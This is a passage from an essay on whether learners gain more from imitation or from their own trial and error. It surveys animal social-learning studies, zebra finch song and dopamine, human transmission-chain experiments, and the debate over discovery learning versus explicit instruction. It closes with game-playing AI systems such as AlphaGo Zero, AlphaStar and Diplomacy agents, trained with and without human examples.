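Chimpanzees did better in a later experiment at a Zambian sanctuary. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups, 66 animals in all, a machine that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole, and push the drawer shut. Each reward required a new ball, so a high-ranking animal gained little by guarding the machine. No chimpanzee managed it in three months, though about 75 balls lay nearby. They clearly wanted the peanuts, because each group once broke the lid off and took them.

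The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her over 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen of the observers learned, each after seeing at least nine successes at close range. The order in which they learned followed who had watched whom, and a model in which they learned without social information received 0.6% of the statistical support. Most observers did not learn, including one that had watched 406 successes.

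The result counts against the claim that apes can acquire only what they could invent. But it depends on the three-month baseline, and thieves took many of the recordings from that period, so the evidence for hundreds of failed attempts is the researchers' own observation. The result also doesn't show that the chimpanzees copied movements. They might have learned that a ball in the drawer produces peanuts and worked out the handling themselves, which would be emulation. Demonstrations don't always help. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* tested four chimpanzees from the same sanctuary under six social learning conditions, and none learned to make and use sharp stone flakes.

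Bumblebees have shown a similar ability. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. A bee in one colony pushed the blue tab all the way, but no bee repeated the move, as one would expect when the reward comes only at the end.

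Even the demonstrators couldn't learn the sequence until the researchers also put sugar under the blue tab, which they then gradually removed. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned it by foraging alongside a demonstrator for at most 13.3 hours, without receiving a reward for the blue tab. Only two of these five went on to open ten or more boxes.

Bridges and colleagues think the bees could have learned without imitating. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had a squeezing demonstrator. If the technique made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in twelve, so the pattern is suggestive at best. An observer that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator ended up making the same movement, and the sugar came soon enough afterwards for the observer to link the two by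 ordinary association.

This explanation is consistent with Sutton's view. *Bumblebee social learning outcomes correlate with their flower-facing behaviour* similarly says that basic associative learning can explain many experiments on social learning across species. An animal can therefore learn from others without a special process of imitation. It benefits just as much as it would with one, because the demonstrator still gives it a success it would almost never have produced by chance.

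### How a zebra finch learns its song

Birdsong is the clearest example of how trial and error can produce a copy. A young male zebra finch memorises the courtship song of an adult tutor, often his father. He babbles formlessly at first, then gradually refines the sounds until they resemble the song he remembers. In *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, Leitão and Gahr (2024) found that babbling begins before he starts to imitate, earlier than researchers had thought, and that it triggers the memorising.

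How closely finches copy a song depends on their access to a live tutor. In *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation*, finches that had a tutor throughout or returned to the same tutor scored about 65 for similarity to his song. Those that first met a tutor after 45 days scored about 52, and those that heard only recordings scored about 48.

A finch gets no food for singing well, so he needs another way to tell whether he is improving. *Correctness is its own reward* describes an internal reward, which the bird presumably constructs by comparing what he hears himself sing with the song he wants to produce. Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues looked for such a signal in *Natural behavior is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (*Nature*, March 2025). They recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, in the part of the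 brain that young finches use to learn song. According to the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025), dopamine rose during successful attempts and fell during unsuccessful ones.

Success here is relative to the bird's recent attempts. Suppose he has been averaging 55 out of 100 and sings a version that scores 62. His dopamine rises, and he becomes more likely to sing that way again. Once his average reaches 70, the same version makes his dopamine fall. Sutton's temporal-difference learning uses the same kind of signal, the gap between an outcome and what the learner expected.

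Kasdin and colleagues compared each attempt with the song that the bird eventually sang as an adult, not with his memory of the tutor, which no one can record directly. They also observed dopamine without altering it. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of song sequences, and adult birds' songs slowly and severely deteriorated. This is evidence that dopamine maintains a learned song, and it makes it more plausible that dopamine also has a causal role in the original learning.

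### A copied goal and a discovered action

Behavioural cloning moves a policy along ∇log π(a*|s), where a* is the demonstrator's action. A finch cannot learn this way, because he hears the tutor's song but never observes the muscle commands that produced it. He has to try an action of his own, a, and listen to the result. A simple RL rule that fits the dopamine recordings would move his policy along

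(r − b)∇log π(a|s),

where r is how closely the attempt matches the remembered song and b is his recent average. Attempts that beat the average become more likely, and worse ones become less likely. This is ordinary trial and error, except that r comes from the tutor.

The finch therefore imitates a goal and discovers the actions that achieve it. Sutton said something close to this when he told Patel that infants "may want to create the same sounds", even though nobody gives them targets for their movements. His account of the process may well be right for both species, but it doesn't explain where the goal comes from. Without a tutor's song to remember, a finch would not arrive at that particular song however much it practised.

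A remembered goal also makes practice far more informative. If a learner at the ten-step lock could tell after each attempt how many of her choices were right, she could change one choice at a time and open the lock in at most 31 attempts instead of about a million. The finch's memory gives him this kind of graded feedback, so he can improve long before he sings anything like the finished song.

Pretraining on text does not need this arrangement. But a robot that watches a video of someone tying a knot must, like the finch, work out for itself how to produce what it observed, and so must a program that sees a finished proof but not the reasoning behind it. Such a system can use the example to define its reward, much as Karpathy suggested. However, r is highest for a perfect copy, so a learner with no other reward gains nothing by improving on its teacher. A hunter who has copied her elder's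 method does have another reward, the number of seals she brings home, and can use it to improve the method.

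## Experiments on handed-down methods, instruction and discovery in people

A hunter who copies her elder's method, and keeps any change that brings home more seals, might improve it without knowing why it works. Boyd and his colleagues think that many traditional tools improved this way, while Pinker gives more credit to reasoning. Researchers study the process with transmission chains, in which each participant acts as a generation, inheriting something from the previous participant, working on it for a few minutes and handing it on. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes an early version in which new people gradually replaced the members of a small group. As they did, the group's paper aeroplanes flew farther and its towers of spaghetti and modelling clay grew taller, although no newcomer had more time than her predecessors.

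### A wheel that got faster

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked French university students to speed up a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set the weights, and a program timed the descent. The students were divided into 14 chains of five, and each student had five attempts. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the speeds they produced.

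A wheel goes faster if its weights are close to the hub, because this lowers its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side. But moving weights outwards to shift the centre of mass raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel has to balance the two.

On their last attempt, first-generation students built wheels that averaged about 124 metres per hour. By the fifth generation, the average had risen to about 146, closing roughly 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel, which reached about 154.

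After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, while guessing would give 3.3. The students' understanding apparently hadn't improved, even though the wheels had. However, the data are also compatible with a rise of up to a quarter of a point per generation, or a whole point over the chain.

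In 14 further chains, students also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Another 32 received one that covered only one of these principles, and they understood that principle better than students without a theory but understood the other one worse. A correct but incomplete theory narrowed what students tried. Those who had read that the weights belong near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and so never saw what an unbalanced one does. Students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding.

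The experiment by Derex and his colleagues shows that a chain of people can improve a device without improving their own test scores. It does not show that a chain outperforms one persistent person, because no one made 25 attempts alone.

### The argument over understanding

The psychologist François Osiurak thinks researchers have concentrated on the social side of cumulative culture and overlooked a skill that isn't social. In *The elephant in the room*, he and Reynaud call this skill technical reasoning, the ability to reason, often without words, about the physical properties of objects and to apply what one has learned to a new case.

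In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recounts that his team found a weakness in the test, which was that "No difference" was always the wrong answer. If students expected the three answers to be right about equally often, they would have chosen it for a third of the questions and lost those marks however well they understood the wheel. That would cap the score at about 6.7 and shrink any improvement by a third. This could hide a small gain in understanding, but probably not a large one.

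Osiurak's team rebuilt the apparatus, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose over the generations along with the wheel's speed.

This result doesn't establish the direction of causation. Students who understand the wheel better may build faster ones, but inheriting a fast wheel may also improve a student's understanding by giving her a better example to learn from. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, add that people in the Lyon experiment learned about the wheel by working with it even when they had no predecessor.

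Högberg and his colleagues ran the experiment a third time, in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. They too dropped the "no difference" option. Speed rose, and scores on the test of paired wheels rose slightly, but people with higher scores did not build faster wheels. Two markers also scored each written theory from 0 to 4, with up to two points for inertia and two for the centre of mass. The average rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and his colleagues conclude that the paired-wheel test was flawed from the start, because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

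That complaint about the test is reasonable, but the theories are imperfect evidence too. Everyone after the first generation had read the previous person's theory and could copy the good parts, so a better theory does not necessarily mean a better understanding. The team also kept comparing its results with the earlier ones and stopped recruiting when extra participants no longer made a difference, so the agreement between the experiments is less independent than it looks.

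Even on the original results, the students weren't searching blindly. In *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of causes is still an understanding. He pointed out that the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. With 20,736 arrangements and 25 attempts per chain, a random search would have covered about a thousandth of the possibilities. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex accepts that technical reasoning is useful but replies that Osiurak and Reynaud neglect the time and energy people would need to learn skills on their own.

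The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Reasoning guides which changes people try, and a chain can keep improvements that nobody can fully explain. Understanding may matter most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing the reason for it will do well until the usual materials run out or the environment shifts, and then won't know what to adjust. The track and wheel stayed the same throughout the Lille experiment, so it could not detect this disadvantage.

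### Playing a game alone, after instructions or after watching

Nearly everyone in the wheel experiment received handed-down knowledge. Measuring how much such knowledge helps requires comparing people who have it with people who don't, on the same task. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison using Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo.

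People in the basic condition were told only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. A second group played a version with the birds and fish blurred beyond recognition. A third read the original instruction manual before playing, and a fourth watched an 86-second video of someone else's game. The video showed competent but not expert play, ranking at the 79th percentile of the games the researchers had recorded.

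| Condition | Players | Average score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Alone, objects blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| After the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |
| After the video | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |

The manual raised the average first score about fivefold, and the video raised it about threefold. People who played alone took about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. The manual appears to have helped more than the video, but the intervals overlap, and a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

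Tsividis and colleagues argue that people can't simply have been copying a policy, because the manual contained no play to copy. They think readers used the manual to build a mental model of how the game works and then planned with that model. This is plausible, though people who watched the video may still have copied the play in it. The scores come only from the first game, so they show a head start but not whether the groups ended up equally good.

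The same researchers compared people with a deep RL program from 2015 that learned from scratch. In Frostbite, people took minutes to pass the score that the program reached after 920 hours of play. The researchers call part of this comparison unfair, because people could already see and the program had to learn to. They chose Frostbite because people were especially good at it. The program eventually beat the people in two of the four games. Later programs learn from far less play.

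Prior knowledge could still matter even though hiding the birds and fish in the blurred condition made no difference. Knowing about real birds is little help in a game where they push the player around, and the water, ice floes and igloo remained recognisable. The players also kept more general knowledge, such as that the screen contains separate objects and that some may be dangerous.

### Advice passed down eight generations

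Most inherited knowledge starts out patchy, unlike a manual, which is complete, correct and written by people who know the game. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) tested whether written advice could build up from nothing. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Everyone played the same ten simple video games, with two lives per game. Coloured blocks stood for monsters, keys, poison and so on, and players had to work out what the blocks did. Afterwards, they could edit the message they had received and pass it on, and part of their pay depended on how well the next person did.

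The first generation completed almost 20 levels over the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before, so the eighth completed between ten and eleven more than the first. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Early authors mainly wrote about dangers, goals and the rules of the game, and later ones added more general strategies, such as not getting trapped.

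Tessler and colleagues then compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average lone player after roughly the same total number of lives, so eight people with two lives each did about as well as one person with sixteen. Games that chains were slow to learn were also slow for lone players (the correlation was 0.87).

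This is the study's most useful result for the dispute between Patel and Sutton. Surprisingly little knowledge was lost when one person handed written advice to the next, even though each newcomer had to start again from the first level. But the chain did no better than one long-lived individual. Its advantage is that knowledge outlasts the people who found it, which only matters when a problem takes longer than one life to solve. An AI system that can keep learning for thousands of simulated lives needs this advantage less than a person does, provided it gets useful feedback along the way.

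The lone players came from a different recruitment website and received different pay, so they weren't a randomly assigned control group. People with unlimited lives may also take more risks. The message box itself helped preserve knowledge, because it opened with the previous text already in place. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that her predecessor had finished, but the next player finished the game because the earlier advice was still there. Writing therefore offers some protection against the loss of skill that Henrich modelled in small groups.

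Other researchers have varied how participants can communicate. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, performance is more likely to improve over generations when people can teach or talk, although copying the most successful solutions is sometimes enough.

### Combining advice with experience

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used games of the same kind to measure the benefit of advice with a proper control group. They randomly assigned 120 people to three conditions of 40. One group played without advice, another read a message from an earlier human player, and a third read a message from a computer model that had played the game. Everyone played five of the ten games. (The paper gives both 10 and 15 as the number of lives.)

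Human advice cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. Players also received a score from 0 to 1 that combined how much of a game they finished with how quickly they did it. Human advice raised this score by 0.12 and the model's advice raised it by 0.15, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. Advice helped most in games with obscure rules or many hazards. It helped little in games that depended on quick reactions, where players still had to practise.

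The computer model learned from advice and play together. It held 20 candidate theories of the game's rules at a time and revised them by Bayes' rule,

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T),

where T is a theory, E is what has happened in play, L is the advice, and P(T) is the theory's probability beforehand. To estimate P(L | T), the researchers asked a language model how likely someone who believed the theory would be to write that message.

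Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that yellow blocks are deadly, and then reads "avoid yellow". If someone who believed yellow blocks were deadly would be 30 times as likely to write this as someone who didn't, the probability rises to 88%. If the player later touches a yellow block and survives, the probability falls almost to zero. Advice and experience are both evidence about the same question, and experience can outweigh advice.

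But it can do so only if the player touches a yellow block. About 11% of the human messages contained errors, and in one game one person wrongly warned that the harmless green blocks were dangerous. The person who received this warning avoided green completely for the first three rounds, and so did the model when it got the same message, while other players touched green about five times. The model explores where its 20 theories make different predictions, so once they all predict that green is deadly, it has nothing to gain by checking. The human evidence here is only one person, but the same reasoning applies to any learner that trusts a warning enough to obey it.

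The model also passed its own advice down chains of artificial agents, and the agents improved over the generations. Without advice, it solved all ten games, whereas a deep RL program starting from scratch didn't solve a single level in the same number of lives. But the model started with human knowledge, because Colas and colleagues had given it the vocabulary in which the games' rules were written. It only had to find the right combination of rules, while the RL program had to learn what the game consisted of. An agent built around a 2024 language model also did poorly and gained little from the advice, though much stronger language models now exist.

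### The cost of teaching to exploration

Correct advice can also keep people from finding things out. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children an unfamiliar toy that could do several things, including squeak. For some children, an adult who evidently knew the toy said she would show how it worked and then made it squeak. For others, she broke off mid-lesson, or an adult who seemed not to know the toy made it squeak, or nobody demonstrated anything.

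Children who had received the complete lesson played almost only with the squeaker. The other children explored widely and discovered more of what the toy could do. In a follow-up experiment, children also explored less after overhearing the lesson given to another child, but not after overhearing it given to an adult.

The children may have been reasoning well. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to have one function or several. A helpful teacher would always stop after showing one function if the toy had no others, but might stop there only 20% of the time if she knew of more. When she does stop, the chance that the toy does anything else falls from 50% to about 17%. An adult who sets off the squeaker by accident would do so in either case, so the chance stays at 50%. Overhearing an adult being taught one function is only weak evidence that the toy has no others, because the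 adult may already know them.

The children learned something true about the squeaker, but they missed the other functions because they assumed the lesson was complete, just as the students with half a theory stopped trying unbalanced wheels. This assumption saves a lot of time when the teacher has covered everything, and most teachers know far more than a preschool child, but it does harm when there is something the teacher doesn't know.

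This is close to Silver and Sutton's worry about human data. The learner at the lock whose prior was badly wrong about one step took far longer than if it had guessed at that step. A model that has learned from human text may be similarly slow to find a method that nobody has written down. A pretrained model doesn't reason about its teachers' intentions as the children perhaps did, but the effect on its search could be similar. The toy experiment suggests a mild remedy, which is to make it obvious that a lesson is unfinished. Children who were taught that way stayed as curious as those who had no lesson.

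### Instruction and discovery in education

Teachers have argued for decades about how much pupils should find out for themselves. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011), by Louis Alfieri and colleagues, combined the results of 164 studies. It separated unassisted discovery, in which learners get a task and little or no help, from enhanced discovery, in which they do much of the work but get guidance, feedback or prompts to explain their reasoning.

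Across 580 comparisons, learners given explicit instruction did 0.38 standard deviations better than those left to discover the material unassisted. The average learner in unassisted discovery would rank at about the 35th percentile of an explicitly taught class. Across 360 comparisons, learners in enhanced discovery did 0.30 standard deviations better than those taught by other methods, so the average learner in enhanced discovery would rank at about the 62nd percentile of a class taught by those other methods.

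The meta-analysis gives good evidence that leaving beginners alone with a problem is a poor way to teach them, and that practice in discovering things can work if someone supports it. The 0.30 figure does not measure the advantage of guided discovery over explicit instruction alone, because the other methods in the second set also included unassisted discovery. It is also an average across many subjects, ages and kinds of help.

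John Sweller's cognitive load theory is the main explanation for why unassisted discovery fails. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once. Beginners searching for a solution use most of that capacity on the search and have little left for noticing the general method. A worked example removes the need to search. As learners store more of the method in long-term memory, examples help them less and solving problems helps them more.

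Lin Zhang, Sweller and two co-authors argued in 2022 that science education policy had embraced inquiry, in which pupils investigate questions themselves, despite controlled experiments that favoured explicit instruction. Ton de Jong and many colleagues replied in *Let's talk evidence* (2023). In their reading of the literature, inquiry produces better conceptual knowledge overall than direct instruction, including in controlled experiments, correlational studies and evaluations of whole programmes. They also said that the best choice depends on the subject, the aim and what pupils already know. They recommended combining the two methods, because inquiry works best with guidance, which can include direct instruction.

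Sweller and colleagues disagreed, arguing that only experiments which change one thing at a time can show which part of a lesson works. A new inquiry programme may also bring new materials, better-trained teachers and more time, so its success is weak evidence for inquiry itself. This is a strong objection to the programme evaluations, but a weaker one to the controlled experiments that de Jong's group cited. The dispute over those experiments is about which comparisons are fair and how much guidance a lesson can contain before it stops being inquiry.

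With their qualifications included, the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Neither side defends leaving beginners without help or thinks that pupils should never solve problems for themselves. They still disagree about the order, as Sweller's side wants explanation to come first for novices, while de Jong's group thinks investigation can usefully begin earlier.

In AI training, the closest parallel to explaining first is the usual order of pretraining on human text, then fine-tuning on examples, then RL. The parallel supports that order only loosely, because Sweller's reason for explaining first is that human working memory is small, and neural networks have different limits. The argument from coverage applies to both people and networks. Guided discovery resembles DAgger, or RL with partial credit or hints.

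### Short tasks and years of learning

When experimenters assign people to conditions at random, they can be fairly sure that advice caused the difference in scores. Nobody can be as sure that it explains the different outcomes of Franklin's and Amundsen's expeditions. But nearly everything in these experiments happens within an hour, whereas Hadza bow-makers practise for decades. Tessler's participants typically took between 47 and 57 minutes to play all ten games, and each session with the wheel in Gothenburg lasted 20 to 35 minutes.

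Brief tasks probably make self-discovery look easier than it is in real life. A wheel reaches the bottom of the track in seconds, and a game character dies at once, so people soon find out whether an idea was good. Someone who shortens a manioc recipe may wait years to find out. The objects in these experiments are also simple enough for one person to work out. In the basket-making experiment of *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket could plan one and, if they worked alone, refine it over several attempts. According to the paper, working out how an object was made is much less plausible when its construction is hard to see.

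Högberg and colleagues list further differences between the wheel experiment and how people learned crafts in prehistory. The students never touched the wheel, and many didn't notice at first that a real one was in front of them. They could read and had studied physics at school, and only a small reward depended on the result. The last participants in the Gothenburg chains knew that nobody would read their theories, and their theories got worse.

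The people who played Frostbite "alone" had already spent decades learning from others. They could read the experiment's instructions, knew what a computer game was, and expected to win points by avoiding some things and collecting others. The gap between 356 points and 1,848 therefore measures only what a few paragraphs added to that knowledge, and it may greatly understate the total contribution of inherited knowledge. A pretrained model that meets an unfamiliar game is a better machine counterpart to such a player than a network with random weights.

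To measure culture's total effect on learning, a researcher would have to raise a child without any culture, which would be cruel. Developers can make a similar comparison with machines by training two otherwise identical programs, one with human examples and one without.

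## Game-playing systems trained with and without human examples

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Google DeepMind trained a neural network for AlphaGo, its first Go program, to predict human experts' moves, then improved the network by RL in games against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and trained without any human games.

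### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network, f, which takes a board position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s).

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats the following loop:

1. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations of the game. At each position it has already examined, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average forecast from earlier visits. U = cP√(ΣN)/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. U therefore favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
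2. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the forecast to the average of every move that led there.
3. The program plays a move. For the first 30 moves of the game it chooses at random in proportion to the visits each move received, and afterwards it plays the most visited one.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result, z, is +1 or −1.
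5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σπ log p, where π is the share of visits each move received. (A small penalty on large weights is also included.)

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the positions it leads to score well in the search, so 1,200 of the search's 1,600 continuations begin with that move. Training then raises the network's probability for the move from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from better probabilities, so it usually finds better moves again.

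The term −Σπ log p in AlphaGo Zero's loss function is the logarithmic loss used in behavioural cloning, with the program's own search in place of the human expert. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns by imitating its own search, which improves as the network improves.

The loop also avoids the problem of the ten-step lock, where an untrained learner almost never succeeds. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins. Because the program plays against itself, each side still wins about half the time as it improves, so the results stay informative.

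### What the Go results show about human examples

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. Someone who played three games a day for 50 years would play about 55,000, so the run amounted to roughly 90 lifetimes of play. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

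The 100–0 result is weak evidence about the effect of human examples, because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same games, the new one was stronger by about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 999 games in 1,000.

AlphaGo Master allows a fairer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It was rated 4,858 to AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 and lost to it 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed features, which could explain the gap instead of the human games. Master had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games had clearly not limited it to human strength.

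The most direct comparison used two networks with the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games, and the other learned by self-play.

| | Trained on human moves | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Higher at first | Higher within 24 hours |

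According to one sentence in the authors' manuscript, the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the manuscript's table of results shows the opposite. The network that agreed more often with professionals played worse, so agreement with experts is a poor measure of skill once a learner can surpass them. But this compares self-play with imitation alone, whereas Patel claims that imitation is a good start for RL. The nearest test of that claim is Master, but its features confound the comparison.

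AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its play reflected territory and influence. It found corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things people learn, so Go can evidently be learned in a different order from the one people teach.

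AlphaGo Zero kept what it learned from one game to the next, like the lone players with unlimited lives in Tessler's comparison. It therefore did not need to pass anything to a successor that started from nothing.

### What people still supplied

In the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper, "without human knowledge" means without human knowledge of how to play well. Silver and colleagues report that the program had the complete rules, including which moves were legal and how to score a finished game. Its network matched the grid structure of the board, and its training used the fact that a rotated or reflected position has the same value. People also designed the search and took the network design from image recognition.

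The rules were especially useful because they gave the program a perfect simulator, with no uncertainty about what a move would do. The program simulated 1,600 continuations before each move, which comes to about 1.6 trillion over the first run if a game lasts 200 moves. A seal hunter cannot rehearse each step this way before taking it.

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used one design for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even though it did not exploit the symmetries of the Go board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero was still the stronger program, which suggests that self-play had taught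 it to choose well which positions to examine. But it had exact rules and an unambiguous result in all three games.

### StarCraft and the value of staying near human play

StarCraft II also has a clear winner, but programs learning to play it need human examples far more. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and directs hundreds of units in real time, while seeing only part of what the opponent is doing. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains why random exploration does badly here. If a program has learned to fight with ground units, building aircraft and using them clumsily will make it lose more often, so RL discourages the attempt. To find out that aircraft are worth having, the program would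 first have to carry out a long series of unfamiliar actions competently.

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of constantly changing opponents, some of which specialised in exploiting its weaknesses, and finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

AlphaStar used the recordings in three ways. They provided its starting weights. During RL, a penalty discouraged it from moving far from the imitating network's choices. It also received extra rewards for following strategies sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. The researchers measured each contribution in a simplified version of the training, with one map and one pairing of the game's three factions:

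| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent 418. The program without human games therefore barely learned to play. Starting RL from the imitating network raised the rating the most, by 871 points, but the result was only 84 points above imitation alone. Adding the penalty and the extra rewards together raised it by another 520 points, so human games remained useful during RL. Without the penalty, the program could presumably abandon a strategy before learning to use it well.

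The experiment covers one training method with a limited budget, so it doesn't show that learning StarCraft from scratch is impossible. The program OpenAI Five defeated a professional team at Dota 2, a comparably complex game, without imitating human games. But Vinyals and colleagues point out that it relied on handcrafted rewards, simplified rules and some hard-coded behaviour. Its developers put some of their own knowledge of the game into the reward instead of supplying examples.

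### Diplomacy and the need for shared conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and it is very hard to win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

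*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play from random weights, without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, most of them useless, but DORA found good ones by making small local changes to combinations that already worked. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 78% of the points against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

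The seven-player game went differently. A score of 14.3%, one seventh, is an equal share.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the separate run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent trained by RL from a human starting point | SearchBot | 36.3% |

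DORA easily beat SearchBot when the other players were copies of DORA, but it performed below average among players trained on human games. It did even worse among copies of an agent trained by the same method from a different random start. Each training run seems to have developed its own conventions.

For example, two allies can capture a territory if one attacks and the other supports, and either can take either role. An agent that plays only with its copies will settle on one of these two equally good arrangements. If two agents have independently settled each of three such decisions, they will agree on all three only one time in eight. Further self-play would not reveal the problem, because each agent's choices work with its own copies.

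In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this problem doesn't arise. A player who has found the best defensive strategy in a balanced game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that games involving cooperation offer no such guarantee, even to a learner with unlimited computation. Their solution was to reward an agent for winning and penalise it for moving away from human play. The agent maximises

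u(π) − λD(π‖τ),

where u is its expected score, π its policy, τ a policy cloned from human games, D a measure of how far π is from τ, and λ the weight of the penalty. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best choice gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a)e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B would score 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 23% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it almost always chooses B. Even a small λ matters when two options are about equally good, because the agent then follows whichever one people use and breaks the human convention only for a clear gain.

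Training for the resulting agent, Diplodocus, modelled players as varying in how closely they followed human habits. In play, the agent used a low λ, which let it depart from those habits when other moves were better, while it still modelled the other players as humanlike.

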